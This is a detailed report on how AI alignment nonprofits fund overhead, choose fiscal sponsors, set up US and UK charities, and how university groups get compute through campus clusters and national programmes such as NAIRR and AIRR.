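A nonprofit without a negotiated indirect cost rate can claim up to 15% of modified total direct costs on federal grants, as OpenGrants' *How do indirect cost rates work?* explains. If its actual rate is higher, it can't recover the difference from the grant unless it negotiates.

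### Underfunded overhead and the MacArthur study

Private foundations have long covered only part of nonprofits' overhead costs. More than half of the 15 largest US foundations paid a flat overhead rate of 15% or less, according to the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan (2019). In its 2015 study of one large foundation's grantees, indirect costs ranged from 21% to 89% of direct costs. In a later project with five foundations, only one of 22 grants covered the work's indirect costs, according to the Packard Foundation, one of the five.

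One explanation is the "starvation cycle", a term from a 2009 article by Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard. Funders distrust overhead, so nonprofits spend too little on it or report less than they spend. Funders then see the low figures and conclude that low overhead is normal.

The MacArthur Foundation, a large US foundation, had limited indirect costs to 15% on project grants, although 70% of its grantees reported higher rates. It hired two consulting firms to find a better figure. *Linking Indirect Costs and Financial Health*, by Summers and Gorra, describes the result. The analysts used the electronic Form 990 returns of 136,929 charities for 2015 to 2017 to calculate each charity's indirect-cost rate. The rate is management plus fundraising costs divided by program spending, the same formula as in the table of alignment nonprofits above. They measured financial health by how many months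 of spending a charity could cover from unrestricted reserves it could easily turn into cash.

An algorithm sorted the charities into 31 groups by type of work, local levels of giving and local economic conditions. Within each group, the analysts took the quarter of charities with the largest reserves and worked out a typical range for their indirect-cost rates. The lowest rate within the range for all 31 groups was 29%.

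MacArthur describes 29% as the minimum rate associated with financially healthy organizations. If 29% is the lowest rate that fits every group, it is the minimum for the group that needs the highest rate, and the minimum for other groups could be well below it. The figure is a cautious choice for a foundation that wants one rate for theatres, clinics and research institutes, but an alignment nonprofit below 29% is not necessarily in trouble. The rate is a percentage of program spending and equals 22.5% of the total budget. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported it as 29% of the total budget, which would be 41% of program spending.

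The study also doesn't establish that spending more on administration makes a charity healthier. The causation may run the other way, because a charity with large reserves can afford more accountants. The indirect-cost rate was a statistically significant predictor of reserves three years later in only 16 of the 31 groups, and in three of those only at the weaker 10% level. By the study's measure, FAR.AI had more than ten months of reserves at the end of 2024, with an indirect-cost rate of 14%. It received $23 million in contributions that year, which probably affected its reserves far more than its administrative spending did.

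Since January 2020, the MacArthur Foundation has paid a flat 29% for indirect costs on most project grants. It considered paying each grantee's actual rate up to 29%, but decided that this would lock in underspending by grantees with low rates. Grantees don't have to justify the money or report how they use it. The foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* also lets them charge a share of rent to the project as a direct cost, so the 29% mostly pays for administrative and fundraising staff and their offices.

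The foundation didn't increase its total budget to pay for this, so projects had to become smaller. A $1 million grant leaves about $870,000 for direct costs at a 15% overhead rate and $775,000 at 29%. Other funders have made smaller increases. The Annie E. Casey Foundation raised its limit from 10% to 20%, according to Funding for Real Change's *Synthesis report*. Coefficient Giving typically allows nonprofits 15%, which is about what FAR.AI reported in 2024 and well below what MIRI reported.

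### The cost of adding one more team

These rates are averages over everything an organization does. A funder who pays an established nonprofit to host another team needs to know the marginal cost, meaning how much the new team adds to administrative spending. This is usually lower than the average because the nonprofit already has a board, an annual audit, a payroll system, insurance and accounts with cloud providers. FAR.AI spent about $184,000 on legal work, accounting and insurance in 2024, and another four researchers would probably have added little to that.

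Other work grows with the number of people. Someone has to recruit the new researchers, arrange their visas, find them desks and check their spending. An operations team can take on some of this work before it has to hire, so the added cost rises in steps.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one operations employee costs $150,000 a year and can support eight researchers, each with $250,000 in direct costs. A nonprofit with three operations staff can support 24 researchers. If it has 20, adding a team of four raises its administrative costs by almost nothing. If it has 22, it must hire a fourth operations employee, whose $150,000 cost equals 15% of the team's direct costs. It can then add six more researchers without another operations hire. Averaged over many teams, the added administrative cost is $18,750 per researcher, or 7.5% of direct costs.

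FAR.AI's growth gives a rough real-world figure for how administrative costs rise with program spending. It was a fiscally sponsored project for most of 2022, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*, so 2023 was its first full year as a separate charity. It spent $2.8 million that year, 77% of it on programs, if one corrects a misplaced decimal point in the figure from Kindora, a fundraising site. That is an indirect-cost rate of 30%, about twice its rate in 2024. Between the two years, program spending rose by about $5.4 million and management spending by about $445,000, or 8 cents of administration for each additional dollar of program spending. Excluding grants to others, which need less administration, the figure is at most 11 cents.

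This is one organization in one year, and some of the administrative hiring may have come later. Spending more on compute also adds much less administrative work than hiring more staff. Administration's share of spending doesn't always fall as an organization grows. MIRI's program spending rose by 11% in 2025, but its management costs rose by 38%, partly because depreciation increased from $32,000 to $143,000.

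A funder can ask the host how many researchers its operations team supports now and how many it could support before hiring. If the team has spare capacity, a 15% limit may more than cover the added cost. As at a university, though, the limit is enough only while other funders pay for the shared staff. A new organization has no spare capacity, so it has to pay a sponsor's fee or make its first operations hire.

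### Low overhead as a sign of efficiency

Many donors judge a nonprofit's efficiency by the share of its spending that goes to programs. GiveRadar, for example, rates METR's 84% as excellent and compares it with a 75% threshold that it attributes to the rating agency Charity Navigator. The idea behind this test is sensible, because money spent on an unnecessary administrator can't pay a researcher. A charity whose management costs keep rising while its research doesn't grow should have to explain why.

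The test is a weak way to compare charities, though. MIRI spent 73% on programs in 2025 and would fail it, but would have reached 79% and passed if it had counted its rent as program spending, as FAR.AI does. Giving grants also lowers the ratio of management costs to program spending. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk funder and campaign group, had management costs equal to 4.2% of program spending in 2025, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements*. Without the $26.7 million it gave to other charities, the rate would have been 10.6%.

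A low ratio can also mean that researchers are doing the administration themselves. If a researcher who costs $200,000 a year spends a fifth of her time on invoices, contracts and cloud accounts, the organization spends $40,000 on administration that will probably appear under programs. Hiring a part-time administrator to do this work for $30,000 would bring a net gain of $10,000 but raise the published ratio. Delays are harder to see in the accounts. A group with nobody to negotiate a compute contract may report very low overhead while its researchers wait for machines.

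A funder can learn more by asking how much the whole organization spends per researcher and what the researchers have to do without. The answers don't measure the quality of the research, but an organization can't improve its spending per researcher just by recording rent in a different category.

### General-support grants

A general operating grant can fund anything within the nonprofit's charitable purpose and has no project budget, so the funder and the nonprofit don't need to agree on which costs are indirect. MacArthur excludes these grants from its 29% rule for this reason. It also excludes some flexible grants to large institutions to run a separately managed centre. This kind of grant would suit a funder who wants to support one alignment group inside a bigger organization.

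A general-support grant also has to cover administrative costs. If FAR.AI had spent a $1 million general-support grant in the same proportions as its 2024 budget, about $874,000 would have gone to programs and $126,000 to management. A project grant of the same size with 15% overhead would have provided about $870,000 for direct costs. At MIRI's 2025 proportions, about $727,000 of the general-support grant would have gone to programs. For an organization like MIRI, whose overhead rate is well above the limit, a project grant leaves a shortfall in overhead funding that general support can cover.

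General support also lets a nonprofit hire an operations manager before it needs one, or keep a team together between project grants. But the funder gives up control over what the nonprofit researches. A funder who wants more work on a particular alignment problem may end up paying for outreach or a shared office instead. MIRI's and FAR.AI's accounts both show that this is possible. A project grant only partly prevents this, because a nonprofit that already planned to work on the problem can move its other money elsewhere.

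## Setting up a new organization

A new organization starts without the operations team that an established nonprofit shares among its projects. Its founders can set up the legal and administrative structure themselves, use a sponsor's, or pay for help. The official fees for setting it up are small, but charitable status can take a long time to get, and the founders' time usually costs more than the fees.

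### Legal form, incorporation and a bank account

Founders first choose between a nonprofit and a company. A nonprofit can receive grants from foundations that give only to charities, and a company can raise investment. Turning a nonprofit into a company later is hard, because a charity can't simply hand its assets to a business that its founders own.

In the US, founders create a nonprofit corporation by filing papers with a state, then get a taxpayer number from the IRS. The IRS decides separately whether the corporation is exempt from tax as a charity under section 501(c)(3). The organization can therefore sign contracts and open a bank account months before it has charitable status.

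In England and Wales, founders usually choose between a charitable company and a charitable incorporated organisation (CIO). A charitable company registers with Companies House, the company registry, and then with the Charity Commission, the regulator. Since February 2026, Companies House has charged £100 for online incorporation, or £156 for the same day, and £50 for the annual confirmation statement if filed online. A CIO deals only with the Charity Commission, which saves some paperwork, but it must register whatever its income, according to the Charity Commission's *How to register a charity (CC21b)*. It does not legally exist until it is registered, so it can't open a bank account while it waits. A team with a grant on offer will usually do better with a company.

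Founders can register an entity within a couple of weeks with professional help, according to *Fiscal sponsorship, ops support, or incubation?*, a forum question from two people starting an AI safety nonprofit. The two had already spent about a month on a founders' agreement, a funding proposal and a system for organizing their work.

### Charitable status

US organizations apply for charitable status on one of two forms. The shorter one, Form 1023-EZ, is only for organizations with annual receipts of $50,000 or less and assets of $250,000 or less, according to the IRS's *Streamlining the 1023*. A group that pays even one full-time researcher will normally exceed the receipts limit, so a funded alignment team should expect to file the full Form 1023.

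The full application for federal tax-exempt status, Form 1023, costs $600 and the short version, Form 1023-EZ, costs $275 as of 2025, according to *Instructions for IRS Form 1023*, an unofficial guide. The IRS decides 80% of full applications within 191 days. In early March 2026, its specialists were still working on applications from September 2025.

Founders can ask the IRS to review a full application out of turn. The IRS accepts a pending grant as a reason if losing it would harm the organization's ability to keep operating, according to its *Applying for exemption*. A founder whose funder doesn't require charitable status would have trouble making that case. An organization that applies within 27 months of its formation can normally have its exemption backdated to the start, which reduces the harm from a delay. It still has to file annual returns while it waits.

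The Charity Commission charges nothing to register a charity, but its queue has grown. ICAEW's *Registering as a charity*, an account from the Commission's registration team, gives an average of 47 working days, or about nine and a half weeks, for successful applications in an earlier year, when the Commission received 8,583 applications. In the year to March 2026 it received 11,759, according to Stone King's *Charity Commission caseload issues continue*, 37% more than in that earlier year. New registrations fell over the same year from 5,046 to 4,650, and the law firm couldn't tell how many of the other applicants had failed, withdrawn or were still waiting. The Commission has promised to improve its response rates, according to Civil Society's *Commission vows to improve response rates as caseloads rise* (2026). Until it does, successful applications will probably take longer than 47 working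 days on average.

| Step | Official fee | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US charitable status, full form | $600 | 80% of decisions within 191 days |
| US charitable status, short form | $275 | 80% of decisions within 22 days, or 120 days if the IRS needs a further review |
| UK company, online | £100 (£156 for same-day service) | Same day at the higher fee |
| Charity registration in England and Wales | None | Average of 47 working days for successful applications in an earlier, less busy year |

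### What a funder needs before it pays

Coefficient Giving will pay a new organization before it has charitable status, but the organization must be a legal entity with its own bank account. Founders who wait until after the funding decision to incorporate therefore delay the payment.

Charitable status affects how quickly the money arrives. For a US charity, Coefficient Giving usually just looks up its status in the IRS database. A nonprofit outside the US normally goes through one of two longer processes. In an equivalency determination, reviewers establish that it is the foreign equivalent of a US public charity. Under expenditure responsibility, the funder tracks how the grantee spends the money and collects reports on it. These processes commonly take 45 to 90 days, though a group that already has an equivalency certificate can finish much sooner. Coefficient Giving doesn't say how long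 its checks on US organizations without tax-exempt status typically take.

Private foundations and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants) are less flexible and often give only to US public charities, according to Ashgro's *FAQs* page. Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects, so it has an interest in saying this, but the restriction is common. A new organization that starts on one flexible grant may therefore need charitable status, or a sponsor that has it, before it can add a second funder.

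### From the board to the first payslip

The Charity Commission expects founders to choose a purpose, structure, name and source of funds, write a governing document and recruit trustees before they apply. A US nonprofit corporation also needs directors. Founders can fill a board with friends quickly, but it takes longer to find people who will question the founders' pay or settle disputes between founders.

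To run payroll, the organization registers as an employer with the tax authorities. In the US, it generally has to do this in each state where an employee works. For staff in other countries, it can pay an employer of record, a company that legally employs people on another organization's behalf. The organization arranges insurance at about the same time. UK law requires most employers to insure against claims by injured staff, and nearly all US states have a similar rule. Landlords and board members often want further cover.

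Visas come late in the setup process because the sponsor has to be a functioning employer. A UK organization needs a government licence before it can sponsor a skilled worker from abroad. In *Lessons learned from two years supporting high impact*, Impact Ops, an agency that sells operations support to nonprofits, describes getting one for Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate, when the charity left its fiscal sponsor. Impact Ops also set up accounts for the charity's new UK and US entities and arranged for it to employ people elsewhere. An alignment group that wants to hire a particular researcher from abroad may find that the starting date depends on this licence rather than on charitable status.

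A small team can put off getting an office by working remotely or renting desks, but it needs accounts and basic policies early. Somebody has to record spending by grant from the first payment. Before the first large computing bill, the founders should agree on who may approve purchases. They also need rules on expenses and conflicts of interest.

A new organization has to incorporate, open a bank account and set up payroll in that order, but it can apply for charitable status at the same time. Professional help with the legal work is fairly cheap. The Foraker Group, which supports nonprofits in Alaska, charges its partner organizations $3,600 to draft the founding documents and complete the IRS application, including the IRS fee. The founders still have to find directors, choose a bank and make the decisions.

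### How fiscal sponsorship works

A project with a fiscal sponsor can put off most of these tasks. Under Model A, the most complete arrangement, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor. Ashgro generally uses this model.

Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit that also hosts a few outside teams, describes how founders apply for fiscal sponsorship in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. After an introductory call, Convergence assesses the project's charitable purpose, the project's funding and its own capacity. It gives an answer within two weeks of the call. It wants projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year and start within six months.

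Once the two sides sign an agreement, the funder pays the grant to the sponsor, which holds the money for the project and deducts its fee. The sponsor employs the staff, including the project lead. The lead chooses the research and manages the team, but the sponsor signs the contracts, pays the bills and files the tax returns. Ashgro gives project leads an online portal that shows how much money remains.

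Model C is a lighter arrangement in which the project has its own legal entity and the sponsor passes money to it as a grant. The project employs its own staff and keeps its own books. This suits founders who have incorporated but are still waiting for the IRS to approve their tax-exempt status.

Under Model A, founders lose autonomy mainly because the sponsor has the final say over the money. The sponsor is liable for what the project does, and a lawsuit over one project could hurt all the others, so it has good reason to be cautious about contracts, hiring and travel. An alignment team might have to wait for someone outside the team to review a cloud provider's terms. Sponsors differ in how closely they supervise, as Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) points out, and some restrict the use of funds much more than others. Founders should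 ask who can approve a $50,000 computing contract and how long approval takes.

A charity's legal limits also apply to its sponsored projects. Ashgro can host policy research, but it can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates for office. Anti Entropy's *Announcing SparkWell*, which introduces a sponsorship program for young projects, rules out directly supporting for-profit ventures.

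### What sponsors charge

Sponsors usually take a percentage of the money that passes through them. This is generally no more than 10% of donations, though some sponsors add a set-up fee, according to *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a guide from NYLPI, a public-interest law group in New York. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* page lists fees for new projects as typically starting at 14%. Two large general sponsors charge less. The Players Philanthropy Fund takes 6% of deposits, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*, and the Social Good Fund takes 8% for Model A or 6.5% for Model C within the US, plus $29 a month.

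The next table applies the published fees to a grant of $1 million that must also cover the fee. Rethink Priorities does not state what its percentage applies to, so the table gives a range, from a fee on direct costs only to a fee on the whole grant. The Convergence figure assumes the fee is added on top of program spending.

| Sponsor | Published fee | Applies to | Fee from a $1 million grant |
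|---|---|---|---|
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% | Monthly deposits | $60,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% | Program spending | About $65,000 |
| SparkWell (Anti Entropy) | 7% | Funds raised or received | $70,000 |
| Social Good Fund, Model A | 8% plus $29 a month | Funds received | $80,000 plus $348 a year |
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% | Project revenue | $50,000–$100,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | From 14% | Not stated | $123,000–$140,000 |

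A fee on receipts and a fee on spending can cost different amounts even at the same percentage. If a project receives $1 million and closes after spending half, a 7% fee on receipts has cost $70,000, while a 7% fee on spending has cost about $35,000. Founders should ask what happens to the fee on unspent money.

The services differ more than one would expect from the percentages. Convergence leaves recruitment to the project. Rethink Priorities runs hiring rounds, sponsors visas, reviews grant applications and plans events. By the end of 2025, it had supported 15 projects with a sponsorship team that now has five people, completed 16 hiring rounds and made 32 successful visa applications. On a $1 million grant, it may cost $60,000 to $75,000 more than Convergence. The extra cost is worth paying if it saves the project from hiring a half-time operations manager, but not if the project is two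 researchers who have no plans to recruit.

Sponsors also have limited places. Rethink Priorities took on those 15 projects from 195 expressions of interest. Many of the rest may have lacked funding or gone elsewhere, but founders can't assume that a particular sponsor will take them. In April, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues announced *Founder Toolkit*, a directory that lists at least seven sponsors, in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (2026).

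A high fee can also exceed a funder's limit on indirect costs. Coefficient Giving usually limits these to 15% of direct costs, or about $130,000 of a $1 million grant. If the funder counts the sponsor's fee as an indirect cost, a 14% fee on direct costs is within the limit, but a 14% fee on the whole grant exceeds it because it equals 16.3% of direct costs.

### Leaving a sponsor

Some sponsors plan for a project's departure from the beginning. SparkWell puts projects on tracks of 6, 12 or 24 months and helps them form a separate entity during that time. Under Model A, a project that leaves needs a new employer for its staff, new contracts and an agreement to transfer its remaining money.

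Sentient Futures, which works on how AI affects animals and other sentient beings, is one of the few groups to have published a timeline. It began as a program called AI for Animals inside Hive, an animal advocacy organization, and separated about a year and a half later. Separating took about nine months from the decision to full independence, according to *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*. The two organizations chose to go slowly, and the account's estimate for many others is three to five months.

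Its suggested schedule starts with the decision and a transition plan. The new organization spends months one to three separating accounts and software, opening a bank account and applying for charitable status. It changes its website and announces the split in months two to four, and settles permissions and final payments in months three to five. In practice, the hardest part was deciding to separate and discussing it.

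The three-to-five-month estimate seems too short given the IRS's processing times. According to the account, a quick split is more likely if the new entity already has tax-exempt status or gets it quickly, but a full application normally takes longer than five months. Hive and Sentient Futures dealt with the gap by switching from direct sponsorship to regranting, in which the parent passes money to the new entity until the IRS decides. A project that wants to leave in five months needs to make a similar arrangement or apply well before it announces the split. After approval, the IRS can take another month or two to add an organization to its public registry, which some software companies check before giving nonprofit discounts.

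Sentient Futures is also not an alignment laboratory. Much of its work went into moving websites, mailing lists and online communities, and clearing up supporters' confusion about which organization was which. A laboratory would have less of this work, but it would need to move cloud accounts, code, access agreements with AI companies and perhaps staff visas. A visa usually ties a worker to one employer, so a team with several sponsored researchers could easily take longer than five months.

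The account recommends leaving a sponsor early, because shared systems become harder to separate as a project grows. Experienced operations staff had also told Hive that sponsoring a project long-term is a heavy burden for a small charity. This advice applies mainly to projects whose sponsor takes them on as a sideline, and less to projects at Ashgro or Rethink Priorities, where sponsorship is an established service.

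### Operations support and incubators

Founders who want their own entity from the start can pay a firm to do the administrative work. Impact Ops sells help with entity setup, bookkeeping, recruitment and checks on donors, among other services. According to its launch announcement, its typical client has a budget of about $1 million and a staff of about ten, and METR was an early customer. The agency doesn't publish prices, but it earned a little over $1 million from more than 50 organizations in its first two years, or roughly $20,000 each. That average includes both single hiring rounds and continuing bookkeeping, so it is only a rough guide to what a client might pay.

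The Foraker Group charges $75 an hour for a staff accountant and $95 for a senior one, so ten hours a week would cost between $39,000 and $49,400 a year. A new organization that outsources its accounting this way keeps full control of its money and hiring, but its board and founders remain responsible for any mistakes.

The incubator Catalyze Impact helps founders find a co-founder, and offers advice from mentors, introductions to a circle of seed funders and a stipend on request (*AI safety incubation program applications open*). It took eleven organizations through its London pilot in the winter of 2024–25, and some received initial funding from its network. Catalyze chose the participants, so their success in raising money can't show how much the program helped.

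Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a six-month residency for founders who have already decided what to build. It gives three to six teams free desks, introductions to funders and hiring help, and takes no equity. It doesn't provide grants, fiscal sponsorship or back-office support, so each team still needs its own legal entity or a sponsor, as well as funding from elsewhere.

In the forum question from the two AI safety founders, operations support is rated best for speed and autonomy, incubation best for cost and for meeting other founders, and sponsorship best for a long-term tie to an existing organization. The comparison seems to come from Impact Ops, which sells operations support, and it underrates the speed of sponsorship. An entity can be registered in two weeks, but without charitable status it can't receive money from funders that require it. A sponsor can receive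 that money as soon as the agreement is in place. Incubation also runs on a fixed calendar. Applications for Constellation's January 2027 cohort closed in mid-November, so founders who missed the deadline have to wait for another round.

These options combine well. SparkWell buys its bookkeeping from Impact Ops, and a team can attend an incubator while a sponsor holds its grant.

### The first hires

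Recruitment takes up a new organization's time before it has any salary to pay. As an illustration, suppose a hiring round brings in 100 applications. Reading them at ten minutes each takes 17 hours, marking 20 work tests takes another 20, and interviewing six finalists for two hours each with both founders present takes 24. With advertising, references and negotiation, the round could easily use 80 hours, or two working weeks for one founder. At an employment cost of $100 an hour, that is $8,000. Most of this work is the same whether the round produces one hire or three. Rethink Priorities recruited 42 people for its projects and had completed 16 rounds by the end of 2025, which suggests two or three hires a round. A founder who expects to need two engineers within six months is usually better off recruiting both at once.

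Competing offers can multiply the cost of hiring. Strong candidates for technical alignment work can often get jobs at AI companies, which pay far more than most nonprofits can. A new organization has little reputation and perhaps one year of funding, so it may lose candidates to established nonprofits as well. If its first choice accepts only half the time and there is no suitable second choice, the founders will need two hiring rounds per hire on average. They can raise the salary, but existing staff may then expect the same, and the grant will support fewer people. A faster decision or a longer contract may be a cheaper way to attract a candidate.

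Hiring an operations person leaves less money for these researchers. In June 2026, an operations specialist with 12 years' experience of young organizations in other sectors argued that AI safety groups tend to hire in the wrong order. According to the specialist, the researchers who found these groups fill the most visible gaps first and end up running operations themselves, which takes time from research that only they can do. The specialist wanted them to hire someone to run operations much earlier, but admitted to being new to AI safety and not having seen first-hand how its organizations get into trouble. The argument also favours the specialist's own profession, but it is plausible. The director of Epoch, a research group that Rethink Priorities used to sponsor, says that Rethink Priorities' team freed hundreds of hours of his staff's time.

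Founders can test the argument with their own calendars. An operations hire is worthwhile when

*h* × *v* > *S*

where *h* is the number of founder hours the hire would free in a year, *v* is the value of an hour of founder research, and *S* is the hire's annual cost. If *S* is $150,000 and founders value their time only at its employment cost of $100 an hour, the hire has to free 1,500 hours a year, or 30 hours a week. Two founders would have to be spending most of one full-time job on administration. If they think an hour of their research is worth twice what they are paid for it, the threshold falls to 15 hours a week between them.

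Once it is set up, a team of two or three people is unlikely to reach even the lower figure, particularly if it has a sponsor. A team that is hiring, moving into an office and applying for visas in the same year may reach it quickly. For teams between those cases, part-time help makes more sense than a full salary. The new hire also needs supervision at first and makes mistakes, so founders may not get all the hours back in the first few months.

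### When a salary becomes cheaper than a fee

A fiscal sponsor's fee grows with the project's budget, according to a City of Chicago guide, while an operations salary stays the same until the work is too much for one person. Hiring therefore becomes cheaper above some budget. If the sponsor charges a fraction *f* of the budget and an operations employee costs *S* a year, the simplest estimate of that break-even budget is *S* ÷ *f*. For a $150,000 employee and a 7% fee, it is about $2.1 million a year.

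This calculation leaves out two things. An independent organization has to pay for its own insurance, annual accounts and legal advice, here *C*. A sponsored project may also already be paying someone for operations work that the sponsor doesn't do, such as recruitment or managing computing accounts. If that work costs *s*, the project saves money by leaving when its annual budget exceeds

(*S* − *s* + *C*) ÷ *f*

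The table uses invented but reasonable figures, with *S* at $150,000 and *C* at $40,000. In the last column, the sponsored project already has a half-time operations employee at $75,000.

| Sponsor's fee | Salary only | With other costs, no operations staff while sponsored | With other costs, half-time operations employee while sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.0 million | $3.8 million | $2.3 million |
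| 7% | $2.1 million | $2.7 million | $1.6 million |
| 10% | $1.5 million | $1.9 million | $1.2 million |
| 14% | $1.1 million | $1.4 million | $0.8 million |

The middle column probably applies to a sponsor that does nearly everything, and the last column to one that handles only money and compliance. On those assumptions, a project paying 14% for full service breaks even at about $1.4 million in annual spending, and one paying 7% for basic service breaks even at about $1.6 million. Most new alignment groups will spend less than either amount in their first year, so a sponsor is normally cheaper than hiring a full-time operations manager.

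Hiring an outside accountant lowers the threshold. If the founders can manage with ten hours of accounting a week at $75 an hour, independence costs about $79,000 a year, including the same $40,000 for insurance, annual accounts and legal advice. That is about the same as a 7% fee on $1.1 million. The founders would have to do the rest of the operations work themselves, however, and if it took enough of their time, it would cancel the saving.

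The break-even point doesn't account for changes in funding. If a project's next grant is half the size, a sponsor's percentage fee also halves, while an independent organization still has to pay its operations manager or dismiss her. A founder with one year of funding may therefore reasonably stay with a sponsor at a budget somewhat above the break-even point. Leaving also takes staff time, which the project recovers only if it lasts long enough.

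Large computing bills make a sponsor's percentage fee worse value. A team that spends $1 million on staff and $1 million on rented processors would pay $140,000 at a 7% fee, half of it for handling a small number of invoices. The extra computing takes the team past the break-even point without adding much administrative work. Ashgro adjusts its percentage for a project's size, number of employees and complexity, and a team with an unusually large computing budget should ask any sponsor for a lower rate on computing. It could also ask the funder or cloud provider to supply the compute directly, so that the money doesn't pass through the sponsor's accounts.

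## Compute available to university researchers

A university group can often use processors without renting them, because the university or a government has already bought them. The group may have machines in its own lab, a share of a campus cluster, time at a national facility, or credits donated by a company. Each of these limits how many processors a project can use or for how long, and the limits matter much more for some kinds of alignment research than for others.

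### Lab machines and campus clusters

A lab that owns a server has the most freedom. A job can run for months, and members can use the machine for any research its funding allows. But labs usually own few processors. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions how much hardware they could use for one experiment, counting both lab and campus machines. The typical answer was four processors for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest type. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no campus cluster and relied on four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer.

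Campus clusters are larger, but a whole university shares them. A program called a scheduler holds jobs in a queue and starts each one when enough processors are free. Most clusters also cap the size and length of jobs so that no group can occupy the machine for long. King's College London's *Scheduler policy* limits each user to eight A100s at once, about 15% of the total, and each job to 48 hours. LRZ, a Bavarian academic computing centre, allows eight processors and 48 hours per job on its AI systems. *Using GPUs*, from KIR Research Computing at a research institute, limits each project to 24 processors and most jobs to 60 hours. Jobs under four hours get the biggest boost in its queue.

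A job that exceeds the cluster's time limit has to save its progress, stop and rejoin the queue. A project that needs 650 H100-hours, the top of the range for the main evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, would take 14 jobs in a row on one processor with a 48-hour limit. If each job waits two days to start, queuing adds four weeks to the four weeks of computing. If the group can split the work across eight processors, the computing takes about three and a half days, and the group has to queue only twice. A campus cluster therefore suits many small, independent runs much better than one long run.

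A two-day wait for compute is realistic. One academic in the 2024 survey reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower. For 41%, the cluster couldn't run one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train.

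Large computing systems at universities are also growing more slowly than those at national laboratories and companies. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 50 leading US universities, estimates annual growth at about 18% for universities, 43% for national systems and 78% for industry. At those rates, the ratio of industrial to university capacity would grow almost eightfold in five years.

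These averages are a poor guide to any one lab's compute. The survey includes only installations with at least 100 GPUs or equivalent performance, so it misses the small servers on which much academic AI work runs. It also excludes cloud credits. A single purchase can also greatly increase a university's compute. Texas A&M was investing $45 million in a system with 760 processors from the H100's generation. The growing gap with industry hardly affects groups that study small models, but it does affect those that want to know whether their findings hold for models as large as the ones companies now sell.

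### What academic hardware could train in 2024

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long pre-training would take on hardware like this. They timed a few training steps for each model on each set of processors, tried different combinations of standard techniques for saving time and memory, and extrapolated from the fastest combination to a full run. The table gives their estimates for Pythia, a family of open language models.

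| Model size (parameters) | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

Training the one-billion-parameter model originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. Optimized training needed 72 GPU-days, or 18 days on four A100s, which would have taken 41 days with default settings. Much of the apparent hardware shortage was therefore a software problem, and a group with a good engineer could do more than expected from its number of GPUs.

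An alignment experiment usually has to compare several models, so the limit on model size is lower than the table implies. Three one-billion-parameter runs would occupy four A100s for 54 days. Three runs at 6.9 billion parameters, the size Tice and colleagues used to study how training data affects behaviour, would occupy them for about 17 months. Each of their runs also used about three times as much processor time as the table implies for eight H100s. The estimates don't include time lost to crashes or queues. Newer processors and software should improve on these 2024 figures, but probably not by enough to make such a study practical on four processors.

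Only 17% of the academics surveyed did any pre-training, all on models with under a billion parameters. Between 70% and 80% used their processors for purposes such as fine-tuning, running existing models or training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Most alignment research in universities involves the same kinds of work.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects US researchers with computing, data and models that federal agencies, companies and nonprofits contribute. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF is turning it into a permanent program. In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening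 America's AI Ecosystem*).

That money pays for coordination, a single national portal, training and user support. The partners still have to supply the processors. NAIRR therefore has no standard allocation, and the compute a project can get depends on which partner's machines or credits it requests.

The best public estimate of the NAIRR pilot's total capacity is from 2024, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calculated that the pilot's machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. One supercomputer, Summit, accounted for 87.5% of that, and it accepted only projects that expected to need at least a fifth of the machine. The remaining facilities added up to about 625 H100s, and some of them offered NAIRR only part of their capacity. The estimate leaves out later additions. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects,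 according to NSF, so most projects probably received modest amounts of compute.

The pilot's call for proposals opened in May 2024, with monthly reviews until the program ended or the resources ran out, according to a copy on Granted AI, a grants website. A monthly cycle is fast for a public funder, though an applicant still needs a partner with suitable machines available. The new operations centre will gradually take over the pilot's functions, so a group applying in late 2026 should check which system handles requests.

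One of NAIRR's four goals is to advance the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, so a university group can qualify with alignment research and doesn't have to present it as medical or climate research. Some partners, however, reserve their contributions for particular fields.

### The UK AI Research Resource

The UK's equivalent, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), consists of two supercomputers. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia processors of the same generation as the H100. Zenith at the University of Cambridge uses AMD processors and opened to its first users in August 2026. The application guidance now lists Zenith in place of an older machine, Dawn. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) runs the application routes, all of which award processor time but no money.

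| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Who can apply | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Universities, companies and other UK organizations | Open |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | UK-registered businesses | Open |
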